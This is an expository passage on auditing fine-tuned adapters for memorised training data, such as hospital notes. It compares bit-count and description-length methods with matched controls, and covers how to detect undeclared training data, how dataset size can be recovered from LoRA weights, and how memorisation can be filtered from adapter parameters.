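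The difference in precision is clearest in Tan and colleagues' controls. They fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions and measured how many fewer bits the model needed for those answers than for the answers to 2,000 unseen additions. The model saved 215 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 19 over three runs. Controls trained on other additions saved an average of 22 bits, with a standard deviation of 36, which showed that the two sets of questions were about equally hard. Three runs per group were therefore enough to detect a saving of about 193 bits specific to the training examples.

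At two bits per weight, that adapter's capacity is 4.4 million bits. If a count of the bits in its weights varied by 0.9% of capacity between runs, the standard deviation would be about 40,000 bits, 200 times the amount Tan and colleagues detected. Their method is more precise because it uses only the model's predictions for the relevant answers, so variation in the weights affects the result only if it changes those predictions.

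### When the auditor doesn't know which records to look for

The advantage of a bit count is that the auditor doesn't have to supply a candidate record. But in this design, whoever builds the controls' training data has to know which records or passages to leave out. The hospital could prepare the data and give the auditor only the finished models, which would keep the notes private. But a hospital that can find the secrets can also test the model for them directly and report the scores.

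A more promising use is to look for undeclared training data. Suppose the hospital says that it trained on 10,000 notes, and the auditor trains controls on those notes using the declared procedure. If the released adapter needs far more bits than any control, the hospital may have used additional data. Unlike a membership test, this comparison doesn't require the auditor to guess what the extra data were. But an undeclared change to the training procedure could also increase the number of bits needed, so the result would be a reason to ask for the training records.

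Some evidence suggests that an adapter's weights can reveal how much data it was trained on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes a method that uses only the adapter to estimate how many pictures an image generator was fine-tuned on. The average error was 0.36 pictures on a test collection drawn from more than 2,000 adapters. The method uses the overall magnitude of the weights and how that magnitude is spread across directions, without compressing them, so an auditor who only wants to know the amount of data may not need a description length.

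An auditor who doesn't know the training procedure can't build a matched control. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) considers this situation for image generators, where people often share adapters without the training data. Its method aims to remove near-copies of training pictures while preserving the artistic style, using only the adapter and the public base model. If a similar filter worked for medical text, it could reduce the risk to patients without anyone first identifying whose records the model had memorised.

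Even a clear difference in description length wouldn't identify a record, because the difference is a single total. The auditor could try to narrow the search by training new controls that omit only half of the suspected records. But if the secrets are spread evenly, this halves the difference and raises the required number of models about fourfold, from 19 to 74 per group. Detecting a single 30-bit secret would take about 18 million models per group. Anyone who can omit chosen records already has them, and could find the memorised ones with much less computation by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to each word.
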